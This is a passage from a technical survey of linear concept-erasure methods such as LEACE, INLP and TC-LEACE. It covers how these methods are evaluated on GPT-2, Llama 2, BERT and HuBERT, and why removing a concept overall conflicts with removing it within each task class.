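It follows that some linear properties hold in either all or none of the equivalent models. For example, in some models, the log-odds of "yes" over "no" after a question such as "Is the text written in English?" are a linear function of the representation of the text before the question. If the relevant subspaces lie within the parts that affect the output, every equivalent model has this property too. Whether a linear subspace exists for such a question can therefore depend on the model's behaviour rather than on the choice of coordinates.

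However, an invertible linear map can change whether a deletion meets the four criteria, because it need not preserve right angles. In the earlier example with x₁ = A + C and x₂ = A, orthogonally deleting (1, 0) fails three of the criteria, but it passes all four after the change of coordinates to x₁ − x₂ and x₂. Deleting the same direction can therefore pass all four criteria in one model and fail some of them in another model with identical behaviour.

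Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a broader negative claim about vectors added to representations to change a model's behaviour. They approximate the effect of a small change v by Jv, where the matrix J contains the derivatives of the model's word scores. If J sends some nonzero vector to zero, adding that vector to v leaves Jv unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect under this approximation.

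Their proof does not quite establish the claim, because J depends on the prompt. Suppose H has two dimensions and the model responds only to the first coordinate on half of the prompts and only to the second on the other half. For each prompt, J sends some direction to zero, but no single direction is sent to zero for all prompts, so v is identifiable. The proof works only if J sends the same direction to zero for every prompt, which is not one of the paper's stated assumptions.

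Their experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B and five traits, such as formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector changed the measured traits by an average of only 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared steering vectors from two methods. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine −0.54), but the results differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that different directions are equivalent. It could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much, since under the linear approximation opposing vectors would normally have opposing effects.

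Positive results require more structure. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) considers many linear regression tasks whose weight vectors all lie in one subspace. For each task, the average product of input and label determines the weight vector if the input covariance is known and invertible. If these vectors span the subspace, the data identify the subspace but not a particular set of axes within it.

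*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) has a result closer to Theorem 4.1. It concerns reward models, which score a language model's answers, and assumes that one block of hidden variables is independent of an observed signal while the rest vary with it. If the variation is rich enough, any model that fits the same process recovers the independent block up to an invertible transformation. For concept removal, that block would correspond to the remaining component. But the independence must hold in the data, and it fails whenever verb and number are correlated. The recovered block also might not correspond to a linear subspace.

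Other approaches use specially chosen data. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) studies sets of examples, each with a different concept held at a fixed value. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in multiple unknown concepts, and recovers the differences by assuming that each pair differs in only a few. Neither result shows that text sampled from a single language model is enough to find a projection that meets the four criteria.

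### Different methods find different subspaces

Naowarat and colleagues found evidence that a concept's subspace in BERT is not unique. They estimated subspaces for gender and profession from short biographies, using either the weights of a logistic regression or LEACE. With both methods, a linear probe on the concept subspace was as accurate as one on the whole representation, but the two subspaces were different. Probes did little better than guessing after the LEACE subspace was removed, whereas removing the logistic regression subspace left much of the information in place.

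They conclude that BERT may encode these concepts redundantly, and warn against describing a concept's structure from one subspace that happens to contain it. The remaining information may exist because the concept itself influences the remaining component, in which case the assumed graph is wrong for that P, or because the context created a correlation, which the graph allows. Ordinary probes can't distinguish these explanations, because they measure information under p.

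Naowarat and colleagues also tested whether subspaces carry over to new data. They tried to isolate the speaker's identity in HuBERT, a neural network trained on speech. LEACE worked almost perfectly when they fitted the subspace and trained the probes on the same 40 speakers. When they fitted the subspace on 40 other speakers, LEACE's guarantee no longer applied, and probes recovered much of the identity information from what remained.

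Fitting the subspace on 1,172 speakers helped only a little if it stayed at 40 dimensions. Raising the dimension, up to 700, removed more speaker information, but the subspace then also contained more information about the speech sounds. Guerner and colleagues' rule of using one dimension fewer than the number of concept values can't be used to choose the dimension here, because there is no fixed list of speakers.

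## How do real models score on these criteria?

Guerner and colleagues measured the four criteria on GPT-2, released in 2019, and Llama 2, released in 2023. Their best results were for whether an English verb is singular or plural, where deleting a single direction removed about three quarters of the information about the concept and did little damage to the rest. Results for other concepts were mixed. Both models are now old, and later evaluations use classifier-based metrics, which measure slightly different things.

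### Estimating the criteria from sampled text

The experiments cover six concepts. Two are grammatical: whether an English verb is singular or plural, and whether a French adjective is masculine or feminine. The other four are whether a restaurant review is positive or negative about the ambiance, food, noise or service. The researchers used GPT-2 Large and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for English, and a smaller GPT-2 trained on less text for French.

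The labels come from fixed lists of words, with pairs such as "français" and "française" for French gender. For the reviews, the lists contain adjectives from ChatGPT, such as "delicious" and "tasteless". The researchers also ended each review with a prompt such as "The food was", so that the next word should express the opinion. LEACE had erased these concepts poorly without the prompts.

They then scored each concept in three steps:

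1. Fit LEACE to representations of natural text, such as Wikipedia sentences for verb number. They left out the value "not applicable", so each concept had two values and LEACE deleted one direction.
2. Sample representations from text that the model generates, recombine their components, and average the probabilities of the listed words.
3. Repeat this for three divisions of the data into training and test sets, with three random restarts each.

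The model nearly always prefers a word that is neither singular nor plural, so including a "not applicable" category would have made erasure look easy. To measure containment and stability, which concern information about the next word other than its grammatical number, the researchers added 3,000 words from outside the lists.

### Ratios that can exceed 1

To make concepts comparable, Guerner and colleagues turned each criterion into a ratio for which higher is better:

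- Erasure: 1 − I_q(C;H⊥) / I(C;H)
- Encapsulation: I_q(C;H∥) / I(C;H)
- Containment: 1 − I_q(X;H∥ | C) / I(X;H | C)
- Stability: I_q(X;H⊥ | C) / I(X;H | C)

They expected all four to lie between 0 and 1, but nothing guarantees this, because the numerators use q and the denominators use the model's own distribution p. For example, the toy model produces "goes" 60% of the time, "go" and "walks" 10% each, and "walk" 20%. With the number axis as the concept subspace, all four shortfalls are zero. Under p, the verb's number already gives a good idea of which verb it is, so I(X;H | C) is only 0.69 bits. Under q, the verb and its number are independent, so H⊥ provides 0.88 bits, and the stability ratio is 1.28.

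For the same reason, a stability ratio of exactly 1 doesn't rule out a loss of information. In this example, a projection that lost a fifth of the information about the verb would still have a ratio of about 1. The formal definition avoids this problem by comparing H⊥ with the whole representation under q, but Guerner and colleagues don't report that quantity.

### Results for the four criteria

The table gives the ratios for the grammatical concepts and for GPT-2 on the reviews. The last row is the average over all concepts and models, including Llama 2 on the reviews.

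| Concept and model | Erasure | Encapsulation | Containment | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Verb number, Llama 2 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 1.05 |
| Gender, French GPT-2 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Ambiance, GPT-2 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Food, GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Noise, GPT-2 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Service, GPT-2 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
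| Mean, all concepts and models | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

For verb number in GPT-2, the remaining component still has 22% as much information about number as the original representation, and the concept component has 52%. The other 26% may be available only from both components together, or it may have been lost when q combined components from different contexts.

GPT-2's result for ambiance shows why erasure isn't enough by itself. Its erasure ratio is the highest in the table, but the concept component contains only 9% as much information as the original representation. LEACE didn't find a direction that carries the model's information about ambiance. Most of that information is lost when the two components come from different reviews.

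Llama 2's result for food has the opposite pattern. The encapsulation ratio of 0.97 looks almost perfect, but the erasure ratio of 0.76 means that the other component still has 24% of the original information, so the two components add up to 121%. Under q, the components can't have more information in total than the recombined vectors. Those vectors must therefore contain at least 21% more information about the opinion than natural ones do, apart from estimation error. The concept component has at most 80% of that larger total. Llama 2 also had the lowest erasure ratio of all, 0.29 for noise.

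The containment ratios are surprisingly low for one-dimensional subspaces. On average, a single direction contained 23% as much information about the next word, apart from the concept, as the whole representation did. Guerner and colleagues take this as a sign that the concepts are highly correlated with other features.

### Why LEACE leaves some information behind

Guerner and colleagues suggest two reasons for the incomplete erasure. Correlated features may have interfered with LEACE, or the model may encode the concept nonlinearly. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

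Another possible reason follows from how the last layer works. The log-odds of "goes" over "go" include the term (o₁ − o₂)ᵀPh, where o₁ and o₂ are the output vectors of the two words. LEACE gives this term the same average in singular and plural contexts. But under q, any variation in the term changes the probability of a singular verb, and so counts as information about number. For a model with only these two words, erasure is perfect only if the term is constant. If P is orthogonal and the representations vary in every direction, P must therefore delete the direction o₁ − o₂. LEACE instead deletes the difference between the class means, which may point in a different direction. With many verbs, each singular-plural pair has its own difference vector, so deleting a single direction cannot erase number completely unless all these vectors are parallel.

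Guerner and colleagues also report an erasure ratio under p, which they call correlational. It is 0.69 for verb number in GPT-2 and 0.75 in Llama 2. On the reviews, it is usually lower than the ratio under q, and they infer that LEACE found the concept direction more accurately than a correlational analysis would suggest. However, they don't explain how they estimated the ratio under p. In a real model, almost every context has its own value of PH, so PH nearly determines H. An exact calculation would give I(C;PH) ≈ I(C;H) and a ratio close to 0. The reported figures must rest on some unstated approximation, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

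They also don't say how they reconciled LEACE, which is generally oblique, with definitions that require an orthogonal projection. They describe LEACE as maximising a cross-entropy loss, but LEACE is computed from a formula, without optimising a loss. Their description is closer to RLACE, which does produce orthogonal projections. If they used the LEACE map directly, their formulas still work, because the two components add up to H. If they used the orthogonal projection with the same kernel, they deleted the same direction but split each vector differently. In the earlier example with x₁ = A + C and x₂ = A, the LEACE split passed all four criteria and the orthogonal one failed three. This choice could therefore have affected every figure in the table.

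### Setting the concept to a chosen value

The researchers also tested whether the concept component controls the model's word choice. They used the intervention formula from the previous section, which combines the remaining component of one context with concept components from contexts that have the desired value. For example, after "The kids", they set the number to singular and checked whether the model gave "walks" a higher probability than "walk".

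This worked very well for verb number. Both models chose the form with the requested number almost as often as they had originally chosen the correct form. It failed for French gender, where the model chose the requested form less often than it had chosen the correct one after erasure. Guerner and colleagues attribute the failure to the French model, and note that smaller English versions of GPT-2 also did worse in preliminary tests.

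Guerner and colleagues could control verb number even though its encapsulation ratio was only 0.52 to 0.55. They conclude that controlling a concept doesn't require finding exactly the right direction, as long as the concept component contains a large share of the information. Success on this test is therefore weak evidence that P is correct. The test also compares only two forms of the same verb, so it wouldn't detect whether changing the number also made the model prefer a different verb.

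They ran a second test on CEBaB, the 2022 benchmark that the restaurant reviews came from. CEBaB pairs reviews with versions in which a person has changed only one aspect, such as the food. The benchmark measures how well a method can predict the resulting change in a sentiment classifier's output by editing the representation of the original review. The table gives the directional loss for five-class sentiment, which is 0 if the predicted change points in the same direction as the actual change and 1 if the two are perpendicular.

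| Classifier | LEACE, deleting | LEACE, replacing | INLP, deleting | INLP, replacing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Replacing the concept component works better than deleting it for BERT and RoBERTa, and beats the best of the benchmark's other methods. For GPT-2, neither replacement nor deletion predicts the direction of the change correctly. Guerner and colleagues write that replacement improved predictions of the direction but not the size of the change for LEACE, and of the size but not the direction for INLP. But in their figures for BERT's five-class task, replacement also reduced LEACE's error in size from 0.71 to 0.61 and improved INLP's direction. The best other method still predicted the size better, with an error of 0.54.

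### Why no one optimises the criteria directly

Guerner and colleagues used LEACE because searching for the P with the best scores would have taken too much computation. Scoring one projection requires combining many values of H⊥ with many values of H∥. With 1,000 of each, that makes a million vectors, and for each one the output layer must compute a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Because q depends on P, a search would have to repeat this after every adjustment to P. Using fewer samples would bias the estimate of mutual information, which depends on logarithms of averages. Guerner and colleagues leave a practical approximation to future work.

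### Four measures based on classifiers

Naowarat and colleagues use linear probes instead of the model's own predictions. This lets them study BERT and the speech model HuBERT, neither of which generates text one word at a time. They choose a concept, a subspace for it, and a second concept, and train four probes:

- Retention is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the concept component.
- Leakage is the accuracy of predicting the concept from the remaining component.
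- Purity is the error rate in predicting the second concept from the concept component.
- Interference is the error rate in predicting the second concept from the remaining component.

Retention and purity should be high, and leakage and interference should be low. The ideal values depend on the data. For example, leakage should fall to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

These measures correspond roughly to encapsulation, erasure, containment and stability, in that order. Naowarat and colleagues use "containment" to mean high retention combined with low leakage, whereas Guerner and colleagues use it to mean something closer to purity.

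The two sets of measures can also disagree. Probes work on natural representations, so if two concepts are correlated, even a perfect subspace can have high leakage. Purity and interference also cover only the second concept the researcher chose, while containment and stability cover everything that affects the next word.

### Gender and profession in BERT

The first experiment used BERT representations of short biographies, each labelled with one of two genders and one of 28 professions. The table compares three ways of choosing the subspace: the weights of a logistic regression, LEACE, and SAL (an orthogonal projection). All figures are percentages.

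| Concept | Method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | SAL | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Ideal | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
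| Profession | SAL | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
| Profession | Ideal | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The gender rows show the non-uniqueness described in the previous section. The logistic regression and LEACE subspaces both predict gender with 99.3% accuracy. A new probe still reaches 98.7% after the logistic regression subspace is deleted, but 58.6% after the LEACE subspace is deleted.

Some of this non-uniqueness arises because predicting a concept and deleting it can involve different directions. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical classifier that Naowarat and colleagues also tested, predicts gender from a weighted sum of the coordinates. LEACE's concept component depends on each vector only through the same weighted sum, and both methods have a retention of 99.3%, but LEACE deletes a different direction from the classifier's weight direction. Deleting the weight direction leaves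 a leakage of 99.0%, because the class means still differ along other directions.

The number of directions INLP deletes isn't a reliable measure of a concept's dimension either. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) argues that this number can change with the coordinates. This undermines claims about how many dimensions a concept occupies, but not all of a study's other findings with INLP.

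Purity and interference also depend on the number of values a concept has. Deleting LEACE's one-dimensional gender subspace raised the error in predicting profession only from 25.3% to 26.5%. Deleting its profession subspace, which has many more dimensions, raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The two subspaces overlap, but only deleting the larger one reveals this.

### How much the choice of projection matters

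SAL and LEACE delete the same directions, so their leakage and interference are almost identical in the table. But they map a vector onto those directions differently, so their concept components contain different information. For the profession subspace, a probe predicted gender with 99.2% accuracy from SAL's component but only 73.4% from LEACE's.

The difference in retention can be large even for a concept with two values. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT models fine-tuned to predict professions. Gender leakage was again about the same (67.8% for SAL and 68.5% for LEACE), but retention was 72.9% for SAL and 95.9% for LEACE. If Guerner and colleagues used an orthogonal version of LEACE, this might explain part of their low encapsulation ratios. It might also make no difference, since retention on the original BERT was 99.1% for SAL and 99.3% for LEACE.

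### Speech sounds and speakers in HuBERT

In the second experiment, the concepts were phones (speech sounds, in 39 classes) and speaker identity. Naowarat and colleagues used representations from layer 11 of HuBERT. They fitted the subspaces on 40 speakers, then trained and tested the probes on 40 others.

For phones, LEACE retained 82.6% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for the whole representation. Leakage was 29.6%, far below the original accuracy but far above the 7.8% from guessing. Logistic regression retained more accuracy, 87.0%, but its leakage was 85.6%.

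Speaker identity was much harder to isolate. The table shows what happened when they fitted LEACE on more speakers and enlarged the subspace.

| Speakers used to fit LEACE | Dimensions | Retention (%) | Leakage (%) | Purity (%) | Interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
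| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| Ideal | | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

After 500 of HuBERT's 768 dimensions were deleted, probes could identify the speaker only 6.9% of the time, while the phone recognition error rose only from 12.2% to 17.1%. Information about phones must therefore be spread widely across the space. But phones could also be predicted from the deleted subspace with about 70% accuracy, so it was no longer specific to speakers.

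### Guarantees on a sample and guarantees on new data

When Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same speakers they used to train the probes, leakage fell to 2.7%, exactly chance level. The theorem on linear guardedness explains both this result and the failures on new speakers. It applies to the distribution used to compute the means and covariances. In practice, these are computed from a sample, so LEACE equalises the class means of the sample rather than those of the population.

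He and colleagues estimate how large the resulting error is for a concept with two values. Suppose we fit the map on n vectors with d dimensions, and a share s of them belongs to one class. In whitened coordinates, let m be the true difference between the class means and m̂ = m + e the difference in the sample. If each coordinate has a variance of about 1 within each class, each coordinate of the error e has a variance of about

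1/(ns) + 1/(n(1 − s)) = 1/(ns(1 − s)).

The projection P deletes the direction of m̂, so Pm̂ = 0 and therefore Pm = −Pe. All that remains of the true difference is the part of the sampling error perpendicular to m̂. When m is large compared with e, the squared length of this remainder is about

(d − 1) / (ns(1 − s)).

The remainder therefore grows with d/n and doesn't depend on how strongly the representation originally encoded the concept. It is also larger for rare concepts. With 5% of the examples in one class, it is about five times as large as with an even split.

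For Gaussian classes, a linear score aligned with this remainder would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2ns(1 − s)))), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With d = 768 dimensions and an even split (s = 0.5), the AUROC is 0.65 for n = 10,000 vectors and 0.55 for n = 100,000. He and colleagues treat this AUROC as a rough upper reference, because a real attacker would have to estimate the right direction from other data.

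Their measurements on CelebA, a dataset of labelled photographs of faces, are consistent with this. They fitted LEACE on roughly 93,000 images at a time, for which the formula gives an AUROC of 0.55 with an even split and 0.56 with a 20:80 split. Linear probes had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On photographs of new people, their average AUROC ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 across the four image models. Nonlinear probes reached 0.863 to 0.903, so sampling error was minor compared with the limits of linear guardedness.

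This sampling error can't fully explain the results for speakers. The formula assumes that new data come from the same two classes, but each new speaker is a new class. The mean vectors of 40 speakers differ along at most 39 directions, and another speaker's mean can lie partly outside them no matter how many hours of speech the first 40 provide. Using 1,172 speakers helped because the number of speakers is what matters. For phones, the classes stay the same, but people pronounce them differently, so the class means may shift between the two groups of speakers.

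An organisation that releases a fixed set of vectors can avoid the problem by fitting the map on those same vectors, as He and colleagues did in a follow-up analysis. That isn't possible for a system that must process new inputs. A report of successful removal should therefore state whether the probe used the same data as the removal method.

### Completeness and selectivity

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby and colleagues instead train their probes on unedited representations and then apply them, unchanged, to edited ones. They reason that a language model isn't retrained after an edit, so the probe that stands in for it shouldn't be either.

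Suppose the concept has k values, and let D be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a method that removes the concept, completeness is

1 − (k/(k − 1)) · D(probe's output, equal probabilities).

For a method that replaces one value with another, completeness is 1 minus the distance between the probe's output and a distribution that puts all probability on the new value. Selectivity is 1 minus the ratio of the change in a probe's output for some other property to the largest possible change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity.

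The experiment used BERT and sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The concept was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"). The table gives the scores at the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
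| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves each vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions they rely on. After this edit, BERT chose the wrong verb form almost every time, although its original accuracy was 98.6%. Guerner and colleagues also found that replacement worked for verb number.

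The removal methods score low on completeness partly because of how the measure works. Suppose a probe's log-odds for "singular" are wᵀh + 2.2, and a projection deletes the direction w. The probe then gives every input a 90% probability of being singular. Its output no longer depends on the subject, but completeness is only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. Even a probe that always predicted the frequencies in the test data, where about 70% of subjects are singular, would score only 0.6.

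Canby and colleagues recognise that equal probabilities are the wrong target for protecting a sensitive attribute, where someone can train a new classifier on the edited vectors. They defend this target for studying a frozen model, since a model that treats every subject as singular is not neutral about number. The requirement is reasonable, but it goes beyond removing information. They also suggest a deeper reason for the low scores. An English subject has to be singular or plural, so no sentence corresponds to a representation without number, and the probe was not trained on anything like one.

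*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models' behaviour, takes a similar view. It tests LEACE only on detecting diseases, where a symptom can be absent, and calls erasure ill-defined for concepts such as gender, where neither value means absence. It attributes this restriction to LEACE assuming that a value of 0 means the concept is absent. LEACE's theorem makes no such assumption, and equalising the means is well defined for any labels. However, it can be unclear how to interpret a model's response to the edited vector. Replacing one value of the concept with another avoids this difficulty, and some removal methods can also do this. In MUtE, for example, Saillenfest uses the separate maps for each class to turn a representation of one class into its counterpart in another, then generates the corresponding text.

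The comparison did not include LEACE or mean projection. At their most reliable settings, INLP deleted 8 directions and RLACE deleted 33, although deleting one is enough to make the means of two classes equal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that INLP also makes random changes to representations. The gap between removal and replacement might therefore be smaller for newer removal methods.

The results also varied by layer. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12. Guerner and colleagues studied only the last layer, so their results for linear subspaces may not hold in earlier layers.

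*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its method, HDMI, reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on all but one set of sentences. All four methods replace a concept's value, so the comparison doesn't show how well removal works on either model.

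## Can a concept be removed both overall and within each task class?

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by draining the chest through a tube. In CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, 39% of the images with a collapsed lung also show a tube, compared with 1% of the others. The diagnosis therefore helps predict whether an image shows a tube, no matter how a removal method changes the vectors.

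### What the task label already reveals

He and colleagues separate two ways of inferring the concept C (here, the tube) when the task label W is the diagnosis. Imputation infers C from W alone, using the association between them. Conditional leakage is the information about C that the released vector PH adds for someone who already knows W, measured in bits as I(C;PH | W). They argue that a hospital that shares vectors for diagnosing collapsed lungs should try to prevent only conditional leakage, because the recipients are supposed to learn the diagnosis.

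In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych et al. (2024) had called the first kind fundamental leakage and warned that it can still be harmful. They also proved that if every input leaves some doubt about its label, any representation that helps predict the label has conditional leakage, meaning that it reveals more about some other attribute than the label does. He et al. avoid this result by protecting only one named attribute.

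Someone who knows only W can still rank inputs by it. The resulting AUROC for C is

1/2 + |β|/2, where β = Pr(W = 1 | C = 1) − Pr(W = 1 | C = 0).

In CANDID-PTX, 88% of images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one, so β is 0.77 and the AUROC is 0.886. If the vectors contain no information about the tube beyond the diagnosis, no attacker can score above 0.886. A higher score therefore proves conditional leakage, but a lower score doesn't rule it out, because the attacker may have missed information in the vectors.

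Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, relied on the weaker inference. Their system transmits vectors computed from face images, which are meant to allow smile detection but hide gender. An attacker with the full vector identified gender with 54.8% accuracy, below the 58.0% possible from the true smile label alone. They concluded that the vector reveals no more about gender than the task prediction does. But a second attacker, who saw only the system's smile prediction, scored 57.4%. The system computes that prediction from the vector, so the first attacker could have scored at least as well and must have missed some of the gender information in the vector.

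### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

Let t be the share of inputs with W = 1. In the task classes W = 1 and W = 0, let m₁ and m₀ be the means of PH, r₁ and r₀ the rates of the concept, and D₁ and D₀ the covariances of PH with C. By the law of total covariance, the overall covariance is the average covariance within the classes plus the covariance between the class averages:

Cov(PH, C) = (1 − t)D₀ + tD₁ + t(1 − t)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀).

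PH linearly guards C over the whole population exactly when the left side is zero. It then follows that

(1 − t)D₀ + tD₁ = −t(1 − t)(r₁ − r₀)(m₁ − m₀).

If the concept is more common in one task class and the task classes still have different means, the right side isn't zero, so at least one of D₀ and D₁ must be nonzero. A linear predictor can then recover some information about C within the corresponding task class. This argument doesn't depend on the form of P, so it applies to nonlinear maps too.

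For example, suppose half the people in a dataset are plumbers and half are nurses, and 90% of the plumbers but only 10% of the nurses are men. After removal, PH is a single number that averages 1 for plumbers and −1 for nurses. The difference in concept rates is 0.8 and the difference in task means is 2, so if PH linearly guards gender, the average covariance within the professions must be

−0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2 = −0.4.

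If both professions have this covariance, the group averages are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Plumbers | 0.56 | 5 |
| Nurses | −5 | −0.56 |

Men average 0.9 × 0.56 − 0.1 × 5 ≈ 0 overall, and so do women, but within each profession women average 4.4 more than men. Most men are plumbers, which would ordinarily give men a higher overall average. Guardedness requires the overall averages to be equal, so the removal has to lower men's values relative to women's within at least one profession.

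If D₀ and D₁ are both zero instead, the overall covariance is 0.25 × 0.8 × 2 = 0.4, so the representation is guarded within each profession but not overall. Both requirements can be met only if plumbers and nurses have the same average representation, which leaves no linear information about profession.

### Stronger forms of removal

Making PH fully independent of the concept doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose PH is independent of gender within each profession. If 90% of plumbers and 10% of nurses pass a yes-or-no test on PH, regardless of gender, then 82% of men and 18% of women pass in the example above, so PH depends on gender overall. Men and women pass equally often only if plumbers and nurses do. If this holds for every test, PH has the same distribution in both professions and contains no information about profession.

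A nonlinear method that achieves I(C;PH) = 0 must therefore leave conditional leakage if PH still contains any information about an associated binary task. The theory in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* avoids this by assuming that the rest of the content is independent of the concept, which rules out any associated task that the content determines. In a simulation that gradually relaxed this assumption, small amounts of dependence made removal only slightly worse.

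Conditional leakage can also occur when the task and the concept are unrelated. Let W and C be independent coin flips, and let PH be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. PH is independent of C, but anyone who knows both PH and W can work out C exactly, so I(C;PH | W) is 1 bit. This leakage is avoidable, since setting PH = W would reveal the task and nothing about the concept.

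*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a version of the conflict remains when removal is only approximate. For a yes-or-no decision, it bounds the sum of two differences between the groups' rates of "yes", the overall difference and the larger of the differences within the two task classes. This sum must be at least |β| times the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates in either group. If β = 0.8 and a classifier says "yes" to 90% of true cases and 10% of the others, the sum must be at least 0.64. Both differences can be small only if the classifier separates true cases from the others poorly or |β| is small.

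### More than two task classes

These results all assume a binary task. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues prove in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) that with three or more classes, a classifier's output can be independent of the group both overall and within each class while still giving information about the task.

For example, suppose 40% of men are plumbers, 30% teachers and 30% nurses, while 20% of women are plumbers, 20% teachers and 60% nurses. Let PH be 1 for every teacher and a random third of nurses, and 0 for everyone else. Then PH is 1 for 40% of men (30% teachers and 10% nurses) and 40% of women (20% teachers and 20% nurses). PH doesn't depend on gender, either overall or within a profession, but it distinguishes plumbers from teachers perfectly.

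Grazioso and colleagues consider such cases exceedingly rare, because a classifier's errors would have to align with the differences between groups by chance. But a removal method could be designed to produce them, at least for linear predictors. Once the concept has no covariance with PH within any task class, its overall covariance with PH is a single vector, and deleting that direction makes the representation guarded both overall and within each class. If there are only two task classes, that direction is the difference between their means, so deleting it removes all the linear task signal. The means of the 28 professions in the biographies dataset can differ along up to 27 directions, and this step removes only one of them.

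### What LEACE and SPLINCE leave behind

For a binary concept, LEACE deletes one direction, the covariance of H with C. The concept may covary with H along a different direction in each task class. If these directions aren't parallel, LEACE can't delete them all, so some covariance remains in at least one class, even if W and C are independent.

SPLINCE also removes the overall covariance with C, but keeps the covariance with W unchanged. That covariance, Cov(PH, W), equals t(1 − t)(m₁ − m₀), where m₁ − m₀ is the difference in task means that forces the leakage. SPLINCE therefore guarantees conditional leakage whenever W and C are associated. It also has the same kernel as LEACE, so the choice between them makes little difference to retrained linear models. On the chest X-rays, their results never differed by more than 0.009.

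### Removing the concept within each class

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which deletes the directions in which H covaries with C inside each task class. The formula is the same as for LEACE:

h → h − R⁻¹QR(h − E[H]),

where R whitens the representation. The only difference is that Q now projects onto the space spanned by R Cov(H, C | W = 0) and R Cov(H, C | W = 1). For a binary concept and task, this deletes at most two directions.

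On the data used to fit it, TC-LEACE makes the mean of PH the same with and without the concept inside each task class. Of all affine maps that do this, it makes the smallest mean squared change, because it is equivalent to applying LEACE to a two-part concept whose part w equals C − r_w for inputs with W = w and 0 for all others. Fitting the map requires concept and task labels, but applying it does not. Eid and colleagues instead use a separate LEACE map for each task class, so they have to predict the class of every new input to choose a map.

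The earlier example from Kumar and colleagues shows the difference. Male plumbers are at (1, 1), female plumbers at (1, −3), male nurses at (−1, 3) and female nurses at (−1, −1). Men and women are equally common, 80% of the men are plumbers, and 80% of the women are nurses. Within either profession, men and women differ by (0, 4), so TC-LEACE deletes the second axis, which encodes gender, and leaves a representation that depends only on profession.

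LEACE deletes the direction (0.6, 1.4), so its output depends only on 7h₁ − 3h₂. That expression equals 4 for male plumbers, 16 for female plumbers, −4 for female nurses and −16 for male nurses. Its average is zero for both men and women, but anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from its value.

TC-LEACE gives up overall guardedness. On the fitting data,

Cov(PH, C) = (r₁ − r₀) Cov(PH, W),

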